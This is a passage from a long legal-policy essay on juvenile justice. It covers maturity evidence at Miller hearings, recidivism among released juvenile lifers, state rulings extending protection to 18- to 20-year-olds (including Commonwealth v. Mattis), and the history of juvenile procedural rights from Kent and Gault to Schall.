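The table could also lead judges to count age twice. In the invented example, a result of "mature" was right only 50 percent of the time in the younger group because maturity was rare there. A judge who accounted for this and then demanded a higher standard of proof for the same reason would be using the same fact twice. A defender of the table could answer that judges don't calculate this way. They hear a story about a boy's life and may forget how unusual a mature 16-year-old is, and a heavier burden of proof roughly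 makes up for that. This is a decent answer, but it makes the table a correction for a habit of judges that Faigman and Geiser don't set out to measure.

Some evidence suggests that the interpretation of these stories depends heavily on who hears them. After *Montgomery*, prosecutors in Philadelphia had to propose new sentences for the city's roughly 325 juvenile lifers, people serving life without parole for crimes committed before eighteen. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli studied these decisions in *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers*. Under District Attorney Seth Williams, prosecutors assessed maturity mainly from the offender's age and the amount of planning. Under his successor, Larry Krasner, they looked more at the setting, such as whether friends were present or an adult had taken part. In the 38 cases that both administrations considered, the average offer fell from 38.8 years to 27.6. Krasner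 had campaigned as a reformer, so much of that difference may reflect a general preference for shorter sentences, but the two groups of experienced lawyers also used different factors to assess maturity from the same files.

### Immaturity at the crime and reform afterwards

The table covers only how mature the defendant was when he committed the crime. Faigman and Geiser complain that the Supreme Court has tended to confuse this with whether he will change. A very immature 15-year-old might keep offending for decades, while a 17-year-old with an adult's judgment might kill someone, regret it and never hurt anyone again. Immaturity reduces blame whatever happens later, but the prospect of reform affects whether the state should ever release the offender.

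The evidence for the prediction is much weaker. Faigman and Geiser quote forensic specialists who found no basis in behavioral science for reliably predicting how an adolescent will turn out years or decades later. They also cite a Texas Defender Service report on 155 capital defendants whom experts had called dangerous, which found the predictions wrong 95 percent of the time. That organization represents defendants, and it relied on prison disciplinary records, which show how people behave under guard. But even if the true error rate were much lower, the predictions would still have a very poor record. Faigman and Geiser also warn of racial bias, because people are more likely to see adults and children of color as violent and likely to reoffend.

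Prediction is harder still when reoffending is rare. Suppose 5 percent of juvenile murderers would commit another serious crime if released in middle age, and a test could detect them with the same 80 percent sensitivity and specificity as before. Of 1,000 offenders, the test would correctly flag 40 of the 50 who would reoffend, but it would also flag 190 of the 950 who would not. Only about 17 percent of those flagged would reoffend. No test of an adolescent's distant future comes close to 80 percent sensitivity and specificity.

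### Juvenile lifers after release

Releases following *Miller* and *Montgomery* have since provided some evidence about what such prisoners do when they get out. *In the wake of Miller and Montgomery* (2024) counts 2,904 juvenile lifers in the United States at the time of *Miller*. More than 1,000 had left prison by 2024, according to *Recidivism Outcomes for Early Release* (2026), a fact sheet from Vera, which campaigns against mass incarceration.

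In Philadelphia, the best-known case, 174 juvenile lifers had been released by December 2019, and police had rearrested six of them, or 3.5 percent. Two of those arrests led to convictions, one for contempt and one for robbery, and the other four cases ended without a conviction. Montclair State University's *New Study Finds 1% Recidivism Rate Among Released Philly Juvenile Lifers* (2020) counts only convictions in its 1 percent figure. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli compare the 3.5 percent rearrest rate with a national estimate that 30 percent of people convicted of homicide offenses are rearrested within two years of release.

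The follow-up was short, averaging 21 months for those who had stayed out of trouble. Later figures are a little higher but still low. Vera reports that 15 of 287 people released in Pennsylvania, about 5 percent, faced new charges within almost five years. *Incarcerated as a child, reentering as an adult* gives a five-year rate of 4.2 percent for Philadelphia. In Washington State, one of 71 people had a new felony conviction after at least three years. Vera puts reconvictions at 3 percent in the District of Columbia, where the law also covers people who offended as young adults. A low rate can still include terrible crimes. Vera cites a news report about a man in the District who killed again after a court freed him early following a murder conviction.

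These people were screened before release, so they were not a random sample of juvenile murderers. Philadelphia's prosecutors considered each prisoner's misconduct, remorse, participation in programs and plans for life outside before offering a new sentence, and a parole decision followed. When Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli wrote, 230 of the 323 resentenced juvenile lifers who had become eligible for parole across Pennsylvania (71 percent) had left prison. The reoffending figures leave out the other 93, who were worse risks if officials chose at all well.

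How much could this matter? Suppose police would rearrest 5 percent of the 230, and 30 percent of the 93 if they were free. The rate for all 323 would then be about 12 percent, more than double the published one. Even on the absurd assumption that every one of the 93 would have been rearrested, the overall rate would be about 32 percent, and two-thirds of the group would have stayed out of trouble. So selection may explain a good deal of how low the figure is, but it can't overturn the finding that most of these prisoners were safe to release. (The calculation leaves out those who were not yet eligible for parole.)

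Age matters at least as much, because the 174 people released in Philadelphia were 51 on average, and hardly anyone of that age commits violent crimes. The comparison with other homicide offenders doesn't adjust for age. *Juvenile Homicide Offenders*, a review of earlier studies, describes 26 Canadians who had killed between the ages of 12 and 19. Researchers followed them only until 28, and courts reconvicted 71 percent, mostly for minor and non-violent crimes. In Massachusetts, courts reconvicted seven of 22 released juvenile killers within about eight years. Both samples are tiny, but they are a reason not to use the Philadelphia figure to predict what a 16-year-old would do if released at 25.

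The sentences were mandatory, so the judges did not have to predict anything about these offenders, and the low rates also do not show that they misjudged them. The rates support a later decision about release, of the kind *Graham* requires for crimes other than homicide. A parole board considering a 50-year-old can review thirty years of conduct that a judge sentencing a 16-year-old has to guess at.

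### What an expert can say in a *Miller* hearing

Suppose a 16-year-old shot a clerk while robbing a store with two older friends. At his *Miller* hearing, a psychologist can properly testify to general findings on adolescents' impulsiveness, sensitivity to peers and regard for the future. If the evidence shows that his friends were shouting at him and that he fired within seconds, she can add that researchers find adolescents' self-control weakest in such conditions. She should let the judge decide whether weak self-control explains why he fired.

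She can also report what she found when she examined him. An IQ score, a history of abuse or a diagnosis is information about this defendant, and there are established methods for collecting it. If she used a test, she should give its error rates and say what kind of people its designers tried it on. A brain scan might suggest something to check, such as an unnoticed injury, but she would then need to look for signs of it in his behavior. *Toward a Jurisprudence of Psychiatric Evidence*, by Fisher, Faigman and Appelbaum, applies the same division to psychiatrists, who have to justify a general finding and its application to a patient on separate scientific grounds.

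The defense expert can't properly say that the defendant's immature brain caused the shooting, or that he had less self-control that night than an ordinary adult would have had. The prosecution's expert can't properly say that he was as mature as an adult. Neither can tell the judge that he is beyond reform, or promise that he will be harmless at forty. Experts often say they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase that Faigman and Geiser regard as a mantra with little basis in science or law.

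A psychologist's training doesn't help her draw conclusions about one defendant from research on groups, because no research shows how to do it. If she guesses, the judge may mistake her guess for a finding. The judge may still be frustrated when she declines, because he or she must then make the same inference without training in psychology.

The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience points out that a court can hear about a defendant's maturity from family, friends, police officers and victims. A teacher who saw him every day around the time of the offense may remember whether he could walk away from a fight, and she knew him before the case gave anyone a reason to call him mature or immature.

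## Deciding at what age protection should end

With a fixed age limit, judges don't have to assess each defendant's maturity, which even psychologists can't do reliably. But two people of almost the same age can then receive very different punishments for the same crime.

### Nyasani Watt and Sheldon Mattis

According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Sheldon Mattis* (2024), 14-year-old Kimoni Elliott stood outside a Boston store in 2011, looking for someone old enough to buy him rolling papers. Sheldon Mattis, an 18-year-old gang member, bought them and asked Elliott where he was from. Elliott named a street, and Mattis thought he belonged to a rival gang. Minutes later, Mattis gave his gun and bicycle to 17-year-old Nyasani Watt, pointed out Elliott and his friend Jaivon Blake, and told Watt to "go handle that". Watt rode up behind them and fired. Elliott survived,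 but Blake died.

A jury convicted both Watt and Mattis of first-degree murder. Watt, who had fired the shots, could apply for parole after fifteen years. Mattis, who was at most twenty months older, had turned 18 about eight months before the crime, so he received a mandatory sentence of life without parole.

The law took no account of the fact that Mattis supplied the gun and gave the order, though some people would punish him more for this. If his and Watt's ages had been reversed, only Mattis would have had the chance of parole.

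### Washington and Michigan end automatic sentences

Offenders like Mattis are emerging adults, meaning people who have turned 18 but are still developing. Courts usually apply the term to ages 18 to 20, while researchers often include everyone up to 25.

Washington's highest court was the first to act. Dwayne Bartholomew was 20 when he killed a laundromat attendant during a robbery, and Kurtis Monschke was 19 when he helped beat a homeless man to death. State law required life without parole for both. In March 2021 the court voted five to four to order new sentencing hearings, according to MyNorthwest's *WA high court says no automatic life without parole for 18-20 year-olds* (2021).

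Justice Gordon McCloud wrote the lead opinion in *In the Matter of the Personal Restraint of Kurtis William Monschke* for four of the five justices in the majority. She found no meaningful neurological difference between a 17-year-old and a person of 18, 19 or 20. She compared the age limit to a Florida rule that had treated any IQ score above 70 as proof that a prisoner was not intellectually disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2014 because an IQ score is only an estimate, and she thought a birthday was an equally crude guide to maturity.

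She also explained where the age of 18 came from. For most of American history, adulthood began at 21. Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942 because it needed soldiers, and the voting age followed in 1971, largely because people thought anyone who could be drafted should be able to vote. So the legal age of adulthood fell for reasons that had little to do with maturity.

Monschke and Bartholomew could still receive life without parole after their new hearings. The ruling requires only that the judge consider their youth and be free to choose a lesser sentence. In September 2025 the court unanimously applied it to a man serving a sentence imposed in 1986 for a murder he committed at age 20, though the justices disagreed about the reasons (Washington Supreme Court, 2025).

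The Michigan case resembled Mattis's. In 2016, 18-year-old Kemo Parks handed a gun to his older cousin, who shot a man outside a convenience store (Federalist Society, *State Court Docket Watch*, 2022). The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for Parks by four votes to three (White, *Mich. court bars automatic life sentences for 18-year-olds*, 2022). His Eighth Amendment argument failed, but he won under Michigan's constitution (Justia, *Michigan v. Parks*). The state constitution forbids "cruel or unusual" punishment, where the federal text says "cruel and unusual", and Michigan's judges read the state's wording as more protective.

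*People v. Parks* covered only 18-year-olds. On April 1, 2025, in a unanimous opinion by Justice Bernstein, the Michigan Supreme Court extended the ruling to people already in prison. Nine days later, over a dissent, it extended the rule to ages 19 and 20. Justice Welch (2025), in *People of the State of Michigan v Montario Marquise Taylor*, reasoned that the findings about 18-year-olds applied equally to people slightly older. Prosecutors can still seek life without parole for offenders aged 18 to 20, but they must overcome a presumption against it by clear and convincing evidence. Otherwise the judge sets a minimum sentence between 25 and 40 years.

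One of the two defendants in that case, Andrew Czarnecki, was 19 when he took part in a robbery and murder. His 18-year-old codefendant pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and received a minimum of 18 years. The plea bargain affected their sentences as much as a birthday had affected Watt's and Mattis's.

### The complete ban in Massachusetts

In January 2024 the Massachusetts court ruled for Mattis by four votes to three. No judge in Massachusetts may now sentence anyone to life without parole for a crime committed before the age of 21, even after a hearing. Flaherty (2026), in *Between Juveniles and Adults*, identifies this as the first state ban on the sentence for people over eighteen. National Review's *Sharply Divided Massachusetts Supreme Court Treats 20-Year-Old Killers as Juveniles* understates the ruling by describing it as a right not to receive a mandatory sentence.

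| Ruling | Ages covered | What it forbids | Can a judge still impose life without parole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monschke* (Washington, 2021) | 18–20 | Automatic life without parole | Yes, after considering youth |
| *Parks* (Michigan, 2022) | 18 | Automatic life without parole | Yes, if the prosecutor overcomes the presumption |
| *Mattis* (Massachusetts, 2024) | 18–20 | All life without parole | No |
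| *Taylor* (Michigan, 2025) | 19–20 | Automatic life without parole | Yes, if the prosecutor overcomes the presumption |

The courts relied on much the same science but drew opposite conclusions about whether to hold individual hearings. Gordon McCloud reasoned that 20-year-olds differ from one another, so a judge must consider each of them individually. The Massachusetts court had decided in 2013 that no judge can reliably tell whether a juvenile is beyond reform, which makes a hearing on the question useless, and in *Mattis* it applied the same reasoning up to 21. The Massachusetts position is more consistent, because Washington's court had banned life without parole for juveniles partly on the ground that judges can't make this prediction. Justice Owens, dissenting in *Monschke*, saw no reason they would do better with 20-year-olds.

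The ban does not guarantee anyone's release. Mattis and Watt can apply for parole after 15 years, while people convicted since the ruling must wait between 20 and 30 years. The parole board had granted parole to 74 percent of the juvenile lifers who had received hearings since the 2013 decision, and refused the rest.

### The evidence heard in *Mattis*

Before ruling, the justices sent the case back to a lower court for evidence on development after 17. Mattis's lawyers called the neuroscientist Adriana Galván and the forensic psychologist Robert Kinscherff, and submitted testimony that Laurence Steinberg had given in a similar case. The prosecution called Stephen Morse, the critic of "brain overclaim". The hearings lasted three days. A different judge, who had not presided over them, then made four findings from the record about people aged 18 to 20:

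1. In emotionally arousing situations, their impulse control resembles that of 16- and 17-year-olds.
2. They are more prone to take risks for rewards than people under 18 or over 21.
3. They are more susceptible to their peers than people over 21.
4. They have a greater capacity for change than older people, because their brains are more plastic.

The factual record is unusually strong because Morse agreed with the other experts about impulsiveness and peers, and the dissenting justices did not dispute the findings. According to the second finding, 18- to 20-year-olds are even at a disadvantage compared with juveniles, which fits the eleven-country study, where sensation seeking peaked at 19.

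The first finding, about impulse control, is limited because the experts also testified that people aged 18 to 20 function much more like older adults in calm conditions. The jury found that Mattis's crime was premeditated, but he armed Watt only minutes after meeting a supposed rival, so it isn't obvious whether he acted in a calm or an aroused state. The majority did not have to decide this because it was ruling on the whole age group. However, many first-degree murders involve planning, and the finding about impulse control applies least to those.

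### The case for stopping at 18

The dissenters' most effective objection is that the scientific findings don't stop applying at 21. Many of the studies in the record grouped 21-year-olds with younger people. Mattis had first asked for protection up to 22, and the limit became 21 when the court paired his case with another defendant's. Justice Lowy took this as proof that the majority had made a legislative choice and presented it as science. In Michigan, Welch conceded that some of the relevant traits last until at least 25, and left the question of 21-year-olds for a later case.

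Justice Cypher pointed out that someone who kills at 20 years and 364 days may now get parole in Massachusetts, while someone a day older may not. She also said that following the research and extending protection to 25 would cover most violent criminals for their entire careers, because most offenders stop committing crimes between 18 and 25.

All of this is correct, but it doesn't support 18 in particular, because the same evidence shows no change on that birthday either. The dissenters needed other reasons to stay at 18, and they offered several.

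One argument for ending protection at 18 is that the law treats 18-year-olds as adults. Owens listed what they may do in Washington without anyone's permission, including marrying, signing contracts, leaving school and joining the army. This is a strong reply to *Roper*'s point that the law keeps juveniles in bad homes and neighborhoods, since the law largely stops doing so at 18. It is a weaker reply to the argument about self-control, since people can usually take their time over a contract or a vote.

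Justice Kafker, who voted with the majority in *Mattis*, answered that Massachusetts withholds some rights until 21, generally those where recklessness is dangerous. A 20-year-old there can't buy alcohol, gamble in a casino, get a license to carry a handgun or become a police officer. But these rules show only that the state wants to prevent harm. It can forbid a 20-year-old to buy alcohol and still hold him fully responsible if he drives drunk and hits someone.

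Lowy also argued that the decision belonged to the legislature. Massachusetts courts ask whether a punishment offends contemporary standards of decency, and he thought legislation was the best evidence of those standards. The legislature had set adulthood at 18 in 1973. In 2020 a state task force recommended gentler treatment for people aged 18 to 24 but excluded murder from every proposal. By his count, 36 American jurisdictions allowed life without parole for murderers aged 18 to 20.

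The task force considered the same research and chose not to include murder, which is awkward for the majority. But Lowy's test, applied strictly, would leave the constitution little effect on punishment. If a statute is the best evidence that a punishment is decent, a court can strike it down only when most other legislatures have already rejected the same penalty. Kafker noted that the court had not deferred in this way in 2013, when it struck down a statute that allowed life without parole for juveniles.

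Victims' families also have an interest in a final sentence. Bartholomew's first trial was in 1981, and Owens objected that reopening such cases would force families through another hearing. Parole can require several hearings. This burden falls on people who did nothing to deserve it, and better brain science won't reduce it. A legislature could reduce it by spacing hearings further apart or by applying a new rule only to future crimes, though the second option would have left Mattis in prison for life.

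### Courts that refused and laws that moved back

Federal courts have been much less receptive. A federal judge in Connecticut overturned a mandatory life sentence for an 18-year-old in 2018, but an appeals court reversed the decision two years later, according to the Columbia Journal of Law and Social Problems' *Washington State Supreme Court Finds Mandatory Life Without Parole Sentences Unconstitutional* (2021). *Roper* set the Eighth Amendment limit at 18, and the successful challenges in Washington, Michigan and Massachusetts all relied on state constitutions. Even in Michigan, an appeals court refused to extend protection to a 21-year-old in 2023, and the state supreme court declined to hear the case.

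Some legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Louisiana returned 17-year-olds to adult court in 2024, only a few years after bringing them into its juvenile courts. In 2022, Parliament changed the law for England and Wales to let judges impose a "whole life order", a life sentence without parole, on an offender of 18 to 20 in exceptionally serious cases. The Massachusetts and Michigan courts both still cited the United Kingdom after this change as a country that forbids life without parole for anyone under 21.

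### Dutch law and the American parole laws

Dutch law ends protection at 18 by default, but judges can depart from this for some offenders aged 16 to 22. Since 2014, they have been able to apply juvenile sanctions to people who were 18 to 22 at the time of the crime, if the offender's personality or the circumstances of the offense justify it. They can also apply adult law to some 16- and 17-year-olds.

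This system covers ordinary crimes as well as murder, so it can help a 19-year-old burglar, while *Mattis* cannot. But the judge has to choose between two very different sets of penalties. Juvenile detention lasts at most two years, though a court can add several years of compulsory treatment. A murderer sentenced as an adult can get life. A close judgment about the offender's personality may therefore affect the sentence as much as a birthday does in Massachusetts.

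Several American legislatures have left the original sentence alone and added a later review:

- The District of Columbia lets people who were under 25 at the time of the crime ask for a shorter sentence.
- Illinois allows parole review after ten or twenty years for most people who offended before 21. Since 2024 it has also ended life without parole for most of that group, though they must wait 40 years for a review.
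- California gives special parole hearings to people who offended at ages up to 25. It excludes those serving life without parole for crimes committed as adults, and its supreme court upheld the exclusion in *People v. Hardin* (2024).

California and Massachusetts have nearly opposite priorities. A 24-year-old who commits a lesser murder can get a youth parole hearing in California but would get no special treatment under *Mattis*. Mattis himself would not have had a youth parole hearing in California with the same sentence.

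A later review can consider the prisoner's conduct since the crime, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much blame he deserved at the time. In Illinois, a person who killed at 20 may be 60 before anyone looks at the case again.

### Which mistakes each rule makes

A fixed age limit protects some mature people and excludes some immature ones, the two errors Justice O'Connor described in *Roper*. Judges who decide case by case can make either error with defendants of any age. A sliding presumption, such as Faigman and Geiser's table of burdens, starts from the defendant's age and lets strong evidence change the result.

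Suppose that courts convict 100 murderers at each age from 17 to 22, and that the number immature enough to deserve protection falls steadily with age, from 70 of the 17-year-olds to 20 of the 22-year-olds. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Rule | Immature but unprotected | Mature but protected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection ends at 18 | 200 | 30 | 230 |
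| Protection ends at 21 | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Judge decides each case and is right 80% of the time | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| Judge decides each case and is right 60% of the time | 108 | 132 | 240 |
| Presumption based on age, with a judge who is right 60% of the time | 110 | 90 | 200 |

In the last row, judges presume that 17- and 18-year-olds are immature and that people aged 20 and over are mature. A judge who is right only 60 percent of the time has no good reason to depart from either presumption, so the judge's own view decides only 19-year-olds' cases.

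In this example, moving the line from 18 to 21 replaces one kind of mistake with the other without reducing the total. Individual judgment is much better than either line if judges are good at it, but it loses that advantage once their accuracy falls below about 62 percent. Nobody knows how accurate they are, and it is discouraging that the Philadelphia prosecutors assessed the same files differently. A presumption is the safest choice under that uncertainty because it lets good judges make exceptions while limiting the damage poor judges do.

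The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness, and the size of the difference depends on the protection. If the protection is a maximum of two years in juvenile detention, giving it to a fully mature murderer is a grave error, so the Dutch have good reason to let judges refuse it. Under *Mattis*, the protection is only a parole hearing after at least fifteen years. If Massachusetts mistakenly gives a mature 20-year-old that hearing, the victim's family may have to attend it, but the board can still keep him in prison. If the state wrongly denies the hearing to an immature 20-year-old, he will ordinarily die in prison however much he changes. For life without parole, that difference justifies a limit of at least 21, even though no study identifies that exact age as the right cutoff.

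## Matching lighter responsibility with procedural rights

Young people get lighter penalties in juvenile court than adults get in criminal court, but for most of the twentieth century they also had fewer procedural rights. The founders of the juvenile court thought this exchange benefited children. By the 1960s, the Supreme Court had begun to doubt that it did.

### The juvenile court's bargain

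The founders of the juvenile court objected to adult courts because children got long sentences there and shared jails with hardened criminals. They wanted a judge to ask how a child had gone wrong and what would help, and cared much less about whether the child was guilty. They thought rules of evidence and arguing lawyers would only interrupt a fatherly conversation. The child would get treatment instead of punishment, but in an informal hearing without procedural rights.

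States justified this with the doctrine of *parens patriae*, under which the state acts as a parent to those who can't look after themselves. On this theory, a child has a right to custody but not to liberty, so a judge who moves a boy from his parents to an institution takes away none of his rights. States called the proceedings "civil", and judges held that children had no right to bail, a grand jury, a public trial or a jury.

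The exchange made sense only if the treatment existed. Surveys in the mid-1960s found that half of juvenile judges had no undergraduate degree and a fifth were not lawyers. About a third had no probation or social work staff, and at least 80 percent had no psychologist or psychiatrist available.

### *Kent v. United States*

Morris Kent was 16 and on probation in Washington, D.C., when police matched his fingerprints to those of an intruder who had robbed and raped a woman in her apartment. His lawyer asked the juvenile judge for a hearing before any transfer to adult court, asked to see the file that court staff kept on Kent, and offered to prove that hospital treatment could rehabilitate him. The judge did not rule on these requests. He signed an order stating that he had made a "full investigation" and transferred Kent, who later received 30 to 90 years for housebreaking and robbery. (The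 jury found him not guilty of rape by reason of insanity.)

In *Kent v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a judge may not transfer a juvenile to adult court without a hearing, a lawyer who can see the file, and a statement of reasons. The juvenile court could have held Kent for at most five years, until he turned 21, whereas an adult court could impose death for rape. A lower court had said that the lawyer's role did not include attacking the court staff's reports. Justice Abe Fortas replied that this was exactly the lawyer's role.

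Fortas based the decision on a local statute, interpreted in light of constitutional principles, and left the wider constitutional question open. But he warned that children might be getting "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's protections nor the care the juvenile court had promised.

### *In re Gault*

Gerald Gault was 15 and on probation in Gila County, Arizona, because he had been with a boy who stole a wallet. On June 8, 1964, a neighbor, Mrs. Cook, complained of a lewd phone call, and the sheriff took Gerald and his friend Ronald Lewis into custody. Gerald's parents were at work, and nobody told them. His mother found out that evening when she sent his older brother to look for him at the Lewis family's trailer.

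The first hearing took place the next day in the judge's chambers. A probation officer, who also ran the detention home, filed a petition that called Gerald a delinquent without saying what he had done. The family did not see it until August. No one testified under oath, no one kept a record, and Mrs. Cook did not attend. The judge questioned Gerald about the call. Gerald's mother remembered him saying that he had only dialed the number and handed the phone to Ronald, but the judge remembered him admitting to one of the lewd remarks.

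Gerald went home after a few days in detention, and his mother received a note on plain paper announcing a second hearing. At that hearing, she asked for Mrs. Cook to come and say which boy had done the talking. The judge told her that Mrs. Cook "didn't have to be present". He then committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until the age of 21, unless the authorities released him sooner.

An adult who made the same call faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail, while Gerald faced up to six years. Arizona allowed no appeal, so his parents used habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether the state is holding someone lawfully. The judge then had to give his reasons from memory. He thought the call amounted to disturbing the peace, and he also considered Gerald "habitually involved in immoral matters", citing a two-year-old report about a stolen baseball glove. That report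 had never led to a hearing, for lack of evidence.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967), eight justices voted to overturn the Arizona judgment. Fortas's majority opinion required these safeguards whenever a juvenile court decides whether a child is delinquent and could then send the child to an institution:

- written notice of the specific charges, early enough to prepare a defense;
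- a lawyer, at public expense if the family can't afford one, and clear notice of this right;
- the right to remain silent;
- sworn witnesses whom the defense can cross-examine, unless there is a valid confession.

The Court did not decide whether Gerald also had a right to an appeal or a transcript, and it left police questioning and the choice of disposition for other cases.

### Why good intentions were not enough

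Arizona's highest court had defended the informality as a way to help children. Fortas answered that a boy in an "industrial school" is locked up, whatever the state calls the building. The informal process had also given Gerald little individual attention. He had two working parents and an older brother, yet nothing in the record suggests that the judge seriously considered leaving him at home. Fortas also thought that states could grant these rights and keep the best features of juvenile court, such as separate treatment and confidential records.

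Arizona's court had argued that warning children of their right to silence would interfere with individual treatment. Fortas cited two sociologists, Stanton Wheeler and Leonard Cottrell, who thought children would feel deceived if a kindly procedure ended in stern punishment, and might then resist help. A confession may also be false. In one New York case, police got detailed confessions to a brutal attack from two 12-year-olds, although one was in the locked ward of a mental institution when it happened.

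This last argument is the strongest because it applies even to a court with excellent staff. A judge who wants to help a boy can still be wrong about what the boy did. Fortas's summary was that "the condition of being a boy does not justify a kangaroo court".

Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Gerald's hearing was unfair but would have required only notice, a lawyer and a written record. He feared that cross-examination and a full right to silence would turn juvenile hearings into criminal trials before states could try gentler alternatives. Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter, recalled James Guild, a 12-year-old whom New Jersey had hanged for murder after a conventional criminal trial. Guild's case shows that full rights don't guarantee a humane punishment. But Gerald had received neither full rights nor a mild sanction, so his case was a poor argument for exchanging rights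 for leniency.

### *In re Winship* and the standard of proof

A New York judge found that 12-year-old Samuel Winship had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. He sent Winship to a training school for 18 months, and the state could extend the stay each year until Winship turned 18. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Winship's lawyer pointed out that the boy could be confined longer than an adult could have been.

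In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt when a state charges a juvenile with a crime. Justice Harlan, who had resisted part of *Gault*, agreed and explained the reason most clearly. The standard of proof determines which kind of mistake will be more common. Suppose a judge thinks each of 100 accused boys is 70 percent likely to be guilty. Under the preponderance standard, he would find all 100 delinquent, including about 30 who are innocent. If he required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, he would release all 100, including about 70 who are guilty. Harlan thought Blackstone's preference for freeing the guilty over condemning the innocent should cover juveniles too, because a boy found delinquent also loses his liberty and is stigmatized.

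Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented because he thought the Court was really protesting against poor staff and facilities, and that juvenile courts needed fewer formalities. The objection to formality is stronger against cross-examination than against a higher standard of proof, since a judge who has to be surer of the facts can still hold a short and friendly hearing.

The Court extended one more protection in *Breed v. Jones* (1975). A California juvenile court had found 17-year-old Gary Jones guilty of armed robbery and then sent him to adult court to face the same charge. As Burke and McLean recount, the justices held that this violated the ban on trying someone twice for one offense.

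### The rights the Court withheld

In *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require juries in juvenile court. Joseph McKeiver, 16, was one of twenty or thirty youths who took 25 cents from three teenagers. According to *Juvenile Courts*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, the evidence against him was mainly weak and inconsistent testimony from two of the victims. The judge put him on probation.

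Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for only four justices. He argued that fairness in a juvenile hearing depends on accurate fact-finding, which does not require a jury, and that juries might make the hearings fully adversarial. He admitted that the juvenile court had disappointed its supporters, but he was not ready to abandon it. If states had to add every formality of a criminal trial, he wrote, there would be little reason for a separate juvenile court.

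Juries also protect people from a biased judge or an overzealous prosecutor, a purpose that the argument about accuracy leaves out. Justice William Brennan voted against McKeiver because he thought a public hearing could provide similar protection. But he dissented in a companion case from North Carolina, where a judge had closed the hearings of Black schoolchildren arrested while protesting about their schools.

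*Schall v. Martin* (1984) was about detention before trial. Police in New York arrested 14-year-old Gregory Martin for allegedly joining two others in hitting a youth with a loaded gun and stealing his jacket and sneakers. A judge detained him under a state law that allowed detention of juveniles who posed a "serious risk" of committing another crime before their next court date. New York had no such rule for adults. Martin spent 15 days in detention. A court later found him delinquent and gave him probation.

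The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist pointed to its safeguards, including notice, a hearing, stated reasons and a limit of 17 days even for serious charges. He also wrote that juveniles, "unlike adults, are always in some form of custody". This revived the old theory that a child has no liberty to lose, although *Gault* had treated a boy's confinement as a serious loss of liberty. The 17-day limit is a better defense, but an appeals court had found that most juveniles held under the law went free once their cases ended, so detention before trial was the only confinement many of them served.

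Rehnquist accepted that judges could predict a juvenile's behavior over a few weeks, while the Court later denied in *Graham* that they could predict it over a lifetime. These positions are compatible, but neither decision shows that judges predict short-term behavior accurately.

### Feld's youth discount and the defense of a separate court

Barry Feld, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that the bargain could not be fixed. His 1997 article "Abolish the Juvenile Court" argued that juvenile courts had come to punish children much as criminal courts punish adults, but with weaker procedures. He thought more money wouldn't solve this because the basic mistake was to combine welfare and punishment in one institution. Many children who need help never commit a crime, and some who commit crimes need no particular treatment, so he thought a state that wants to help children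 should do so without waiting for them to offend.

Feld would try young people in ordinary criminal courts, with all of an adult's rights and some extra protection, such as a right to a lawyer that they could not waive. A "youth discount" would shorten their sentences according to age. He suggested, as an illustration, that a 14-year-old might get 25 to 33 percent of the adult sentence and a 16-year-old 50 to 60 percent.

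The discount depends only on age, so nobody has to measure a defendant's maturity. Anyone can also see how much leniency a defendant received by comparing the reduced sentence with the adult one. But the reduced sentence can still be excessive if the adult sentence is. If 16-year-olds received 60 percent of the adult sentence, one facing an adult term of 60 years would serve 36. Crimes punishable by life in prison would also need a separate maximum, because nobody can calculate 60 percent of a life sentence in advance.

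Scott and Steinberg agree with Feld that young offenders deserve less punishment, but their 2008 book *Rethinking Juvenile Justice* defends a separate juvenile system. Most teenagers who offend will stop as they mature, provided they can finish school, find work and form ordinary relationships. Teenagers need responsible adults, decent peers and practice in making their own decisions, all of which are hard to find in adult prisons. A separate system can therefore protect the public better and treat offenders more fairly.

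A 2007 review by an independent task force supported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that juveniles transferred to adult court generally went on to commit more violence than similar youths who stayed in juvenile court. Prosecutors tend to transfer the worst cases, which makes the groups hard to compare, though the better studies tried to adjust for this.

Feld can reply that he would keep young prisoners in separate institutions, so ending the juvenile court need not mean sending children to adult prisons. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether legislators would keep both the discount and the separate institutions after a notorious crime. States can also keep the juvenile court and add the missing rights. Texas, Massachusetts and other states allow juveniles jury trials and still have working juvenile courts, which suggests that Blackmun's fear was exaggerated.

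### How often children go without a lawyer

*Gault* required courts to offer a lawyer but allowed families to decline. A presidential crime commission had just recommended going further and appointing a lawyer automatically whenever a child might face coercive action. Figures in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion suggest why this matters. In Washington, D.C., about 85 to 90 percent of families waived the right to a lawyer when the court told them about it at the first hearing. In New York, where courts assigned lawyers known as law guardians, a lawyer was present in the great majority of cases.

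No agency regularly counts waivers across the country, so later evidence is patchy. Feld compared six states using data from the 1980s. In California, New York and Pennsylvania, between 85 and 96 percent of juveniles had a lawyer, compared with 38 to 53 percent in Minnesota, Nebraska and North Dakota. Differences this large more likely reflect how each court presented the choice than what children preferred.

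Good statewide figures can also hide a bad court. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, more than half of the children who appeared before Judge Mark Ciavarella in the mid-2000s had no lawyer, and he sent many of them away for minor offenses. He and another judge had secretly accepted millions of dollars from people connected with private detention centers. Pennsylvania's highest court later threw out thousands of his rulings, and the state restricted children's waivers of counsel. Defense lawyers in every case might have exposed the pattern years earlier.

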